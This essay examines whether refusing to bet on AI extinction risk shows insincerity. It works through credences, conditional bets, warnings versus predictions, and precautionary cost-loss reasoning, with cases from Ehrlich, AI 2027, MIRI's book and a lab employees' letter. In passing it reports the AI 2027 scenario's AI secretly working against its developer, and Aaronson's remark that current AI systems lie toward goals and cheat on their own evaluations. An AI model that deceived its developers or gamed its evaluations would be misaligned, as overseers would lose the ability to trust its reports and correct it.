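# Belief, Advocacy and Precaution in Demands to Bet on AI Risk

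## What a demand to bet on AI risk asks of a speaker

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think it may kill everyone, and they say so in public. Critics often challenge them to bet on it. The challenge rests on an old idea in philosophy and economics that people's bets are a better guide to their beliefs than their words, and many critics take a refusal as proof that the speaker does not mean it. Whether those critics are right depends a good deal on what the speaker said. A warning about AI can express how probable the speaker thinks a catastrophe is, but also what they want done about it, what they assume for the sake of planning, or whatever they hope will persuade people.

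The argument over sincerity reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post on the social network X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe that "it could kill us all by the end ...", as quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the risk above 10 percent within the next decade.

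In a hypothetical case, a researcher estimates a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone before 2030 if nobody slows its development, and a 2 percent chance if governments and companies do. She argues for slowing it, and a sceptic responds by challenging her to bet.

The speaker has given the sceptic two figures, a date, and a condition. Both figures depend on something else being true, so neither is an unconditional claim about whether AI will kill everyone. The sceptic has not named the odds or said whether he wants to bet on the world where AI development slows or the one where it continues.

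### From a degree of belief to a price

A credence is how probable a person thinks something is, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The researcher's credence in catastrophe without a slowdown is 0.10. Credences are private, and the usual way to reveal one is to ask the person at what price they would bet.

The open textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses a bet on the weather as an example. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.8, and for 70p she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She gains 30p if it rains and loses 70p if it doesn't. Weighting each result by her credence in it gives an average gain of 0.8 × 30p − 0.2 × 70p = 10p, so by her own estimate the ticket is a good buy. At 80p the average gain is zero, and at 90p she would do better to sell such tickets than to buy them. She is therefore indifferent between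 buying and selling at 80p, and that price, as a fraction of the £1 prize, is her credence.

Bookmakers quote odds instead of prices, but each can be converted into the other. A person who pays 80p for the £1 ticket risks 80p to win 20p, which is 4 to 1 on. In general, odds of *a* to *b* against an event correspond to a probability of *b*/(*a* + *b*), and a credence of *p* corresponds to fair odds of (1 − *p*) to *p* against.

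| Event | Credence | Fair price of a £1 ticket | Fair odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, in the textbook case | 0.8 | 80p | 4 to 1 on |
| A fair coin lands heads | 0.5 | 50p | evens |
| AI kills everyone before 2030, no slowdown | 0.10 | 10p | 9 to 1 against |
| AI kills everyone before 2030, slowdown | 0.02 | 2p | 49 to 1 against |

The philosopher Bruno de Finetti went further and defined a person's probability for an event as this price. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* states the prize in units of utility (how much the outcome is worth to the person), because a pound means more to a poor bettor than to a rich one. At the fair price a person should be willing to take either side of the bet, which people who demand bets tend to forget. If the sceptic offers the researcher an even-money bet on extinction, then by her own figures she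 should turn it down or ask to take his side.

Extinction is also awkward to bet on, because nobody would be left to collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man in Britain who bet on the end of the world during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds if it came. The economist Bryan Caplan, who has made two bets on the end of the world, avoids this problem by paying the pessimist at the start and collecting later if the world is still there, as he explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026).

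### Why critics ask for a stake

A bet tests a speaker's stated belief by putting something at stake. Immanuel Kant, in a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason* that Econlib's *Advantage Kant* (2011) reprints, called betting the usual touchstone of firm belief. He observed that a man who defends a proposition with total confidence may turn out to be "persuaded enough for one ducat but not for ten". Frank Ramsey gave the idea its modern form in 1926, when he treated probability as "a measurement of belief *qua* basis of action". For Ramsey, every decision is a kind of bet. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home risks a wet coat on the belief that it won't rain, and an explicit wager only spells out the terms of such a bet.

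The economist Alex Tabarrok supplied the slogan in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). He argued that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs an honest speaker, as the rain ticket shows. Someone who announces a credence of 0.8 expects to gain 10p on the 70p ticket if they believe it, but to lose 40p if they privately think 0.3. A bluffer who knows that someone will hold them to the ticket therefore has a reason to keep quiet. Tabarrok was defending the forecaster Nate Silver, who had offered a critic a bet. Silver's model gave Barack Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 to win re-election (a probability of 75 to 80 percent). Tabarrok argued that Silver did not need to back Obama to prove his honesty, and that at the odds his model implied he should have been content to let a coin decide which candidate he backed.

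Demanding a bet has a second benefit, even when it catches nobody out, because two people who want to bet have to agree on what would count as winning. Tabarrok later argued in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* that even small bets make people think more carefully and say more exactly what they mean. The sceptic's challenge might help in this way even if no money changes hands, because it would force him and the researcher to settle which of her two figures they are arguing about.

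Caplan holds the harshest version of the view. In Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), he wrote that intellectuals who refuse to bet on their beliefs are "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". Readers objected that a refusal might come from dislike of risk. One reader, signing himself James, argued that someone too risk-averse to bet even a small part of their own wealth on a claim should not think it secure enough to justify a policy that curtails other people's freedom. His argument bears directly on the researcher because she wants such a policy. It would make firms stop doing something profitable, and the cost would fall mostly on others.

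James's argument works well against a speaker who is certain in public and hesitant in private, but it is much weaker against the researcher, who has never claimed that the catastrophe is likely. She would be asking other people to pay for protection against something she expects not to happen. Whether that is reasonable has little to do with her willingness to bet.

Even supporters of betting do not treat a single wager as a direct measure of what someone believes. Caplan grants, in Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, that most individual bets are only marginally informative about who is right, and that a long record of them is much more so. De Finetti wanted prizes kept small so that differences in wealth would not distort the price, but Ramsey pointed out that people may not bother about trifles. Tyler Cowen, who writes *Marginal Revolution* with Tabarrok, thinks small personal bets are more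 like loyalty to a sports team than evidence of belief. Still, a person who claims near-certainty and then declines generous odds for a sum they would hardly notice gives their audience some reason to doubt the claim. A sceptic is entitled to say so, but needs to be sure that the person did claim near-certainty.

### Four things one sentence can carry

Suppose the researcher shortens her position for a television interview to "AI could kill us all, we must slow down." Most people who give such warnings in public use sentences of about this length, and this one is vague enough to mean at least four different things.

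Some warnings about AI are predictions, statements that something will happen or is more likely than not to happen. A prediction is true if the event happens, justified if the evidence makes the event more likely than not, and sincere if the speaker's credence is above one half. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, as writing that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". By writing "expect", he commits himself to a probability above one half, given that condition. The researcher whose figures put the odds at 9 to 1 that everyone will still be alive in 2030, even if nobody slows down, has made no such commitment, and everyone's survival would not show that she was wrong.

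She is estimating a risk, but the word "could" is too vague to convey her estimate, since it fits 1 percent and 60 percent equally well. An estimate of 10 percent is justified if it fits the evidence she has, and sincere if it matches her credence. Whether it is true is harder to establish, because a single outcome can't confirm or refute it. Events given a 10 percent chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, but there is no series of extinctions in which to check that rate. The published figures also refer to different events. Axios sets Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent for human extinction beside a 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for things going "really, really badly".

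Some speakers have no exact figure to give. Christiano also wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports, but he gave no number. Axios observes that inside an AI company, "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Philosophers call an opinion that fits a range of probabilities rather than a single number an imprecise credence. Someone whose opinion covers everything from 5 to 20 percent might buy the £1 ticket at 5p or less, sell it at 20p or more, and decline every price in between. A sceptic whose offer of 12p is refused may easily mistake this uncertainty for bad faith.

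"We must slow down," by contrast, is a precautionary claim, meaning that a possible harm deserves action now, whether or not it is likely. Justifying it requires comparing the precaution's benefits with its drawbacks. The researcher's case for slowing down rests on the difference of eight percentage points between her two figures. If a slowdown left the risk at 10 percent, she could still be alarmed, but her argument for slowing down would fail. She is sincere if she wants the slowdown for the reason she gives. The probability she needs may be quite low. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity could not be confident of surviving is enough to call for urgent investigation and precautionary spending. One respondent did not dispute the 1 percent but argued that further effort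 should go elsewhere because companies, universities and some governments already take the risk seriously. A bet on extinction could not have settled this disagreement.

A speaker can also estimate a risk without calling for precaution. Forlini (2026) assumes this when she complains in *Fortune* that Coxon failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone was supposed to do about it. Listeners, however, tend to fill in the remedy themselves. Axios compares the laboratories' figures to a warning from a head of safety at Boeing, who tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Anyone who heard that would want the programme stopped and would not ask what odds he was offering.

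Finally, the sentence can be a bid for attention, which is a form of advocacy (speech meant to win attention or support for a course of action). A bid for attention succeeds or fails rather than being true or false. Coxon's succeeded, with more than 150 million views within two days by Forlini's count. A bid is honest if the speaker believes the sentences they use to make it, and in September many people doubted that the speakers did. Hubinger's reply came weeks before Anthropic's stock market flotation, and some observers read it as calculated fear marketing. Others reasoned from conduct, much as the sceptic does. As the software engineer Goedecke summarises their view in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, anyone who truly believed such things would be bombing data centres instead of posting on Twitter. Goedecke finds the doomsday scenarios too silly to believe, but still thinks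 the people who describe them are sincere, because they have been writing about the same beliefs for about two decades, starting when nobody had a share price to raise. This record is decent evidence against the marketing theory, but weaker evidence that any particular percentage is the speaker's real one. Pressure on public figures also doesn't necessarily push their stated percentages upward. Coxon accused executives and senior researchers of softening their language in the press to sound sensible.

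A speaker can do several of these things at once, and can also plan as if the catastrophe were coming without believing that it is. The researcher's sentence expresses a risk estimate poorly and a call for precaution clearly, and on television it is also a bid for attention. The sceptic who says "then bet me" has probably taken it as a prediction. Whether she accepts his bet or refuses it, it is unclear which of the four he has learned anything about.

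## Predictions, warnings and scenarios

The sceptic may have taken the researcher's sentence as a prediction, in which case he will think she was wrong if everyone is still alive in 2030. That test is right for only some statements about the future. The easiest way to tell which ones is to ask what would show each statement wrong.

| Kind of statement | Example | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
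| Prediction | "AI will kill everyone before 2030" | People are alive in 2030 |
| Risk estimate | "There is a 10 percent chance that it will" | The evidence at the time supported a very different figure |
| Conditional prediction | "If nobody slows AI down, it will kill everyone before 2030" | Nobody slows it down, and people are alive in 2030 |
| Precautionary claim | "We should slow AI down" | A slowdown costs more than the protection is worth |
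| Warning | "AI may kill us, so take care" | There was no good reason to fear the harm |
| Scenario | A story in which AI escapes human control in 2027 | The steps could not happen, or could not lead to one another |

A scenario is a story about how events might unfold, written to help people think about the future. Events almost never follow the story, which is a flaw only if the author also offered it as a forecast. A warning is a statement that harm may come, made so that the hearer can prevent or avoid it, and it achieves its purpose if the hearer does so.

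### How a warning can be right when no harm comes

The philosopher J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that saying something is usually also doing something. A farmer who says "There is a bull in the field" may be describing the view or warning a walker, and we can't tell which from the words alone. Someone who warns that a bull is about to charge when it isn't has still given a warning, perhaps a sincere one. But Austin thought we would call the warning mistaken, much as we would a statement. So a warning has to fit the facts, but the relevant fact is whether the bull was dangerous. The warning can be correct even if the walker gets over the gate before the bull reaches him.

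John Searle set out the conditions for a proper warning in *Speech Acts* (1969). The speaker must have reason to believe that an event will occur and that it is against the hearer's interest, and it must not be obvious to both of them that it will occur. Taken literally, these conditions support the sceptic. The researcher thinks the chance of catastrophe is at most 10 percent, so she has no reason to believe that one *will* occur and cannot properly warn anyone about it.

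Searle acknowledged part of the problem, noting that his conditions covered only categorical warnings and that most warnings are probably hypothetical, of the form "if you don't do this, that will happen". Even the hypothetical form seems too strict. People warn their guests about icy steps without being accused of insincerity, although most guests who use icy steps don't fall. A better condition is that the speaker has reason to think the risk is worth the hearer's attention. How large the risk must be depends on how bad the harm is and how burdensome it would be to avoid.

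Warnings are still open to criticism. A warning's merit depends on what the speaker had reason to fear at the time, whether or not harm follows. Someone who warns guests about ice on a dry day in July has given a bad warning, even if a guest then falls for another reason.

### Claims with a condition attached

The researcher's 10 percent is her credence in catastrophe if nobody slows AI development. To get from there to an unconditional credence she also needs a view on how likely a slowdown is. Suppose she gives it an even chance. Then she weights each of her two figures by the chance that it will be the relevant one:

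0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

By her own estimate, a ticket that pays £1 if humanity goes extinct before 2030 is worth 6p, ignoring the fact that she couldn't collect. If the sceptic offers her one for 8p, she should turn it down. He may then say that she doesn't believe her own 10 percent, since anyone who did would pay 8p for a ticket worth 10p. But her 10 percent is the chance of extinction if nobody slows down, and his ticket pays out on extinction whether or not anyone does.

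Bettors' standard remedy is to call the bet off if the condition fails, an arrangement de Finetti used to define conditional probability. The sceptic sells the researcher a £1 ticket for 10p and agrees to refund the 10p if a slowdown happens. She puts the chance of a refund at 50 percent. She sees a 5 percent chance (half of 10 percent) that nobody slows down and the catastrophe comes, which would gain her 90p, and a 45 percent chance that nobody slows down and nothing happens, which would lose her 10p. Her average gain and average loss are both 4.5p, so 10p is her fair price. It stays at 10p however likely she thinks a slowdown is, because that likelihood only affects how often the bet stands.

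This is a much better test of what she said, but if a slowdown happens, both parties get their money back and nobody learns whether 10 percent was reasonable. Her case for slowing down rests on the difference between 10 percent and 2 percent. Pricing that difference would take two bets, one conditional on a slowdown and one on its absence, and only one of them could ever take effect. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a slowdown, including whether a six-month pause by one company qualifies.

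The price of a called-off bet reflects how likely a person thinks an outcome is in the worlds where a condition holds, which can differ from the condition's effect on that outcome. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI turns out to be hard to control. If it is hard, the risk is 20 percent without a slowdown and 4 percent with one. If it is easy, there is no risk either way. The averages match the researcher's own figures of 10 percent if nobody slows down and 2 percent if everybody does. Now suppose that if AI is hard to control, alarming accidents will reveal this and governments will slow it down, but that they won't slow it down if it is easy. A ticket on catastrophe without a slowdown is then worth nothing, because AI goes unslowed only if it is easy to control, while a ticket on catastrophe with a slowdown is worth 4p. Someone who used those prices to guide policy would conclude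 that slowing down is dangerous, when it removes four-fifths of the risk.

### Warnings that prevent what they describe

The researcher's warning might itself help bring about a slowdown. The sociologist Robert Merton described the "suicidal prophecy", the opposite of a self-fulfilling one, which fails to come true because it changes what people do. In a 1936 essay, he gave the example of Karl Marx's forecast that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Socialists spread the forecast, workers organised partly in response, and their unions slowed the developments Marx had predicted.

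Marx may not have intended that, but Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, thought that prophets of doom do. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) he argued that such a prophet speaks in order to avert what he foretells, that it would be deeply unjust to mock him afterwards because things hadn't turned out so badly, and that having been wrong might be his achievement. Jonas also recommended a "heuristic of fear", the deliberate effort to imagine what a technology could destroy. The phrase has since appeared in the literature on risk regulation. Wang (2025), in *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks*, describes it as an active, rational and forward-looking concern, distinct from ordinary fright.

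The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought Jonas had left a problem unsolved. People who expect a warning to succeed don't really expect the harm, so they don't act. Dupuy's answer, which he calls enlightened doomsaying, is to treat the catastrophe as fixed in the future, barring some accident, so that people act to prevent it. He retells a parable by Günther Anders in which Noah, tired of being ignored, dresses in mourning for the people who will drown in the coming flood. Noah tells his neighbours that he mourns them in advance so that his mourning may prove false, and that evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark.

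A speaker who follows Dupuy will make flat predictions and hope they fail. Listeners then can't tell how likely the speaker thinks the outcome is, which is a serious drawback for a public expert. A researcher who gives conditional estimates avoids this problem. Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent without a slowdown and 2 percent with one, and her warning raises the chance of a slowdown from 50 percent to 75. Her overall probability of catastrophe falls from 6 percent to 4, because 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. She has nothing to retract, because both conditional estimates stay the same.

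Sceptics will object that people who warn of an AI catastrophe can claim to have been right if it happens and to have prevented it if it doesn't, so they have told us nothing about the world.

The objection is fair against a certain kind of prophet, but "the warning worked" is a factual claim that people can check. For it to be true, somebody must have taken the precaution, and the precaution must explain why the harm did not occur. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons would destroy the ozone layer. Governments restricted the chemicals from 1987, and scientists then measured the fall in chlorine in the stratosphere, so people can check each step of the explanation. The millennium bug is a less clear case. Firms and governments spent enormous sums repairing old software before 2000, and very little broke, but very little broke in Italy or Russia either, where people had done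 much less. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on old computers and benefited from fixes made elsewhere, which may be right but has to be shown.

If AI development carries on at full speed despite the warning and everyone is alive in 2030, the researcher also can't claim that her warning prevented a disaster. The outcome would still favour her 10 percent estimate over a 90 percent estimate by nine to one, because she would have given survival a 90 percent chance, while someone who put the risk at 90 percent would have given it only 10.

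### Paul Ehrlich's scenarios and his predictions

The best-known dispute over whether a warning was a prediction concerns *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that population growth would outrun the food supply. One chapter sets out three scenarios for the following decades, one ending in nuclear war and another in a plague. In the most optimistic, as many as half a billion people starve, and Ehrlich challenged readers to come up with a more optimistic one. He described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events meant to aid thinking, and wrote that none of his would come true as stated.

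In the book's last chapter, Ehrlich considers what happens if he is wrong. He compared the choice to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because a mistaken believer loses little. If he was right, he wrote, controlling population would save the world, and if he was wrong, people would still be better fed and better housed. This precautionary argument can hold even if famine is unlikely, but only if people lose little by taking the precaution. Ehrlich's proposal did not meet that condition because, according to Reason, he wanted population control at home "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

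In their 2009 essay *The Population Bomb Revisited*, Paul and Anne Ehrlich called the scenarios in their book their biggest tactical error. Critics kept citing the scenarios as failed predictions, although the Ehrlichs had said in the book that they weren't predictions. They also admitted that the scenarios had been very inaccurate, especially in their timing.

They had a point about the scenarios, but the book opens with an unconditional prediction, with no "may". Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was over, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever crash programmes anyone began, and that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate". The death rate kept falling, and the famines of the 1970s killed a few million people. Jonas's defence, that people may have acted in time because of the warning, does not help Ehrlich, because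 he had said in advance that acting would make no difference. If better crops and food aid averted the famines he predicted, he was wrong about that.

He never entirely stopped making such predictions. Half a century later, *Reason* notes, he conceded to *The Guardian* that many of the book's details and timings were wrong, under a headline that called the collapse of civilisation a "near certainty within decades".

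Ehrlich also accepted a bet. In 1980 he and two colleagues wagered with the economist Julian Simon that five metals would rise in price over ten years. After adjusting for inflation, all five fell. According to Leo Magazine's *The Bomb That Never Went Off*, Ehrlich sent the cheque, immediately argued that the bet had measured the wrong thing, and kept making much the same case until his death at 93. Metal prices are a poor measure of famine, but he and his colleagues had chosen the metals. His prediction about the death rate, a better measure of famine, had also been wrong.

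### *AI 2027* as story and forecast

In April 2025 a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that invites the same confusion. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 and produces an AI system that secretly works against it. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence, the story splits into two endings. The race continues in one, and a slowdown leaves humans in control in the other. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group hadn't found any good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

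Unlike the Ehrlichs, the *AI 2027* team wanted people to judge their accuracy. They described the story as their best guess, wrote "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and said that risking being wrong in public would let others judge years later who had been right. They also called it one of many possible futures and did not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Their launch post added that they were highly uncertain, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author, carried the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

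These descriptions are consistent. A story made of ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, has about an 11 percent chance of happening as written, but it can still be more likely than any other story of the same length. So an author may offer a best guess about the whole course of events and still firmly expect it not to happen.

The date in the title of *AI 2027* caused more trouble. When the scenario was published, 2027 was its writers' most likely year (their mode) for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, here meaning AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task). Their medians, the points by which they thought arrival as likely as not, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2025, 10 percent in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 16 percent in 2028 and smaller chances in each later year.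 Her mode is 2027, but her median falls at the end of 2028, and she thinks it 65 percent likely that 2027 will end without AGI. Kokotajlo has said that the writers considered moving the whole story back by about a year, but decided that this would take too long and change little. That decision was sensible for a scenario, but it is awkward if the work is read as a forecast, because the title names a year.

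Several newspapers then compared the old mode with newer medians and reported that the doomsayers had pushed back their predicted date for catastrophe. The AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had never been confident of 2027. It conceded that it had not displayed its medians very prominently, and listed them.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
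|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts did slip, by between two and four years in nine months, so the newspaper reports had a real basis. The timelines then began to shorten. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for an earlier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. An update in August moved the group's dates slightly closer again.

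AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable ones at roughly 65 percent of the pace in the story. For example, the score on a standard test of programming skill was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, when the story predicted 85, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the story at about $20 billion a year. By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70 and 90 percent, and admitted that a predicted Chinese push to merge the country's AI projects hadn't happened. In April 2026 an outside scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and 4 as behind. It was too early for a firm verdict on the other 22.

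That is a good record for a forecast this detailed, and far better than Ehrlich's. But the graded items mostly concern what AI systems can do and how much money and computing power go into them. Nobody can yet grade the part that frightened people, in which the AI turns on its makers, and accurate revenue forecasts are weak evidence about whether that will happen.

In the August update, the forecasters also acknowledge that they had never settled whether they were predicting what would happen or what would happen if nothing held development back. Some of them had been assuming one while their published notes implied the other. They have now chosen the second, so their dates are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows it down, the forecast no longer applies, just as a slowdown cancels the researcher's bet. The choice is reasonable, but for sixteen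 months anyone who wanted to bet against these dates could not have known which claim the bet was about.

### A confident book and a cautious letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make an explicitly conditional prediction in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Lawfare quotes as the book's thesis their claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that they consider this an easy call.

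This is a confident prediction, and a sceptic is entitled to hold them to it, but only on the condition that superintelligence is built. They leave the date open. In *The Problem*, an essay published shortly before the book, MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Suppose someone is 95 percent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone and gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving before 2030. Their credence in extinction by that route before 2030 is 0.95 × 0.20, or 19 percent, so they should refuse an even-money bet that it will happen, however sure they are of the book's thesis.

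Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), three founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, think the thesis can't be tested. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that the book should be full of evidence, given its title, and isn't. Strictly speaking, people could refute the thesis by building a superintelligence in this way and surviving, but that test would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build one. The argument therefore has to rest on earlier evidence, such as how present systems behave, and the critics are right to ask for it.

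The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a blog post that shares the book's title, found some of that evidence persuasive, noting that AI systems already lie in pursuit of goals and cheat on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned they would. He was still much less confident of doom than the authors. He doubted that intelligence and goals are as separate as they suppose, and suspected that an AI trying to take over the world would run into practical bottlenecks. Yet he finished the book convinced that governments should be more cautious, and thought that a reader who agreed with only a quarter of it would reach the same conclusion. He could accept the authors' call for caution without sharing their level of confidence.

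The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, asks for less and predicts less. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it within about a day. Nolan (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The full text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, gives no probabilities and doesn't mention extinction. The signatories write of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and say that society "may need the option to buy time".

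Soares thought this understated the danger. Experts disagree, he wrote, over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 percent, and if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understates the danger but defended its vagueness, because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the risk. That seems right, but it undercuts his claim that the letter unmistakably shows many employees to be terrified. Some of them plainly are. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race" in which companies and countries must coordinate in order to survive. But a colleague who goes by viemccoy also signed the letter, despite opposing a stop and looking forward to "a thousand beautiful futures".

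Kokotajlo revised his probabilities for how the world will handle AI, largely in response to the letter, and became more hopeful. In the researcher's terms, he now thinks a slowdown is more likely. That lowers the unconditional risk but doesn't settle how dangerous AI would be without a slowdown.

A sceptic could still argue against the signatories that the tools won't work, that governments will abuse them, or that the risk is too small to justify the trouble. But it would be odd to ask the signatories to bet on extinction. Dean Ball, who signed as OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that he did not know whether or when it might be necessary to slow AI down, only that it would be negligent to have no plan for doing so. He could consistently hold that view and refuse every bet on extinction.

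## How a small probability can justify a large precaution

Ball could want a plan for slowing AI down without expecting to need it, because the value of a precaution depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is. Emergency doctors likewise test many patients with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one who is having a heart attack would be far worse than running an unnecessary test.

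### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Without the precaution, the expected loss (the loss weighted by its probability) is *p*₀ × *L*. With it, the expected loss is *p*₁ × *L*, plus the cost *C*. The precaution is worth taking if the second total is smaller than the first:

*p*₁ × *L* + *C* < *p*₀ × *L*, or equivalently (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *C*

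The researcher puts *p*₀ at 10 percent and *p*₁ at 2 percent, so a slowdown is worth up to 8 percent of *L* to her. She can think a slowdown is well worthwhile even though she believes everyone will probably survive with or without one.

Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, 8 percent is 640 million lives. Suppose an optimist believes that advanced AI would end death as soon as it arrived. On that view, each year of delay would mean about 60 million deaths, roughly the number that now occur in a year, and a ten-year delay would mean about 600 million. That is still less than 640 million, so if he accepted the researcher's two figures, he should accept the delay, and he would do better to dispute the figures if he opposes it.

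The action threshold is the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth its cost. The researcher thinks a slowdown would remove four-fifths of the risk. If that fraction is the same however large the risk is, the slowdown is worthwhile when 0.8 × *p*₀ × *L* exceeds *C*, so the threshold is *C* / (0.8 × *L*).

| Cost of a slowdown, as a share of *L* | Action threshold | Worth it at 10 percent? |
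|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.125 percent | Yes |
| 1 percent | 1.25 percent | Yes |
| 5 percent | 6.25 percent | Yes |
| 10 percent | 12.5 percent | No |

An even-money bet on extinction is worth taking only for someone who thinks extinction is more than 50 percent likely. Someone who thinks it is less likely than that, but likely enough to justify a slowdown, can consistently demand the slowdown and refuse the bet.

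The worse a possible harm is, the less likely it has to be to justify a precaution of a given cost. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, imagine some evidence that an experimental nuclear reactor will melt down. Evidence too weak to justify stopping a reactor that might kill ten people could be strong enough if the reactor might kill ten billion. They worry that developers and environmental groups will disagree about how bad the damage would be, and that somebody will have to decide whose assessment counts. Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, replies that every rule for weighing costs has this problem, and that ordinary politics exists to deal with it. That seems right, though it is unlikely to reassure an AI company that would bear much of the cost of a slowdown.

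The sceptic can dispute any of the four quantities. The researcher's estimates are weak because both of her probabilities cover only the period up to 2030. If a slowdown only delayed the catastrophe from 2029 to 2033, everyone would gain four years, which is worth having but is much less than 640 million lives saved for good. She needs some reason to think people would use the extra time to make AI safer.

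### Tornado warnings

Meteorologists use a simple version of this reasoning called the cost-loss model. It assumes that protection costs *C* whether or not the storm comes, and prevents the whole loss *L* if it does. Suppose a factory manager can send everyone to a shelter, which would cost $2,000 in lost work and prevent $100,000 of harm if a tornado struck.

| | Tornado hits | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
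| Everyone shelters | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Everyone keeps working | $100,000 | $0 |

If the probability of a tornado is *p*, continuing work costs *p* × $100,000 on average. This is more than the $2,000 cost of stopping whenever *p* is above *C*/*L*, or 2 percent. At a 5 percent chance, the manager should stop work, even though no tornado will hit the factory on 19 out of 20 such days.

The US National Weather Service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025 (Graham, 2026). Its local offices issue a warning when somebody has seen a tornado or radar indicates one (Congressional Research Service, *Tornadoes*, 2025). Most warnings are false alarms. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) defines the false alarm ratio as the share of warnings that no tornado follows. The official goal is a ratio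 of at most 71 percent, and the Service met it in nine of the twelve years since 2011. The ratio used to be higher, at 76, 74 and 77 percent in fiscal years 2003 to 2005 (National Weather Service, *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President’s Budget*).

At a false alarm rate of about 70 percent, a forecaster who bet $1 at even odds on a tornado each time the Service issued a warning in 2025 would have won about 900 bets, lost about 2,100, and ended the year down about $1,200. Those losses wouldn't show that she disbelieved her warnings. Each warning was justified if the chance of a tornado was above the threshold for issuing one. That threshold is low because half an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience and a tornado can kill.

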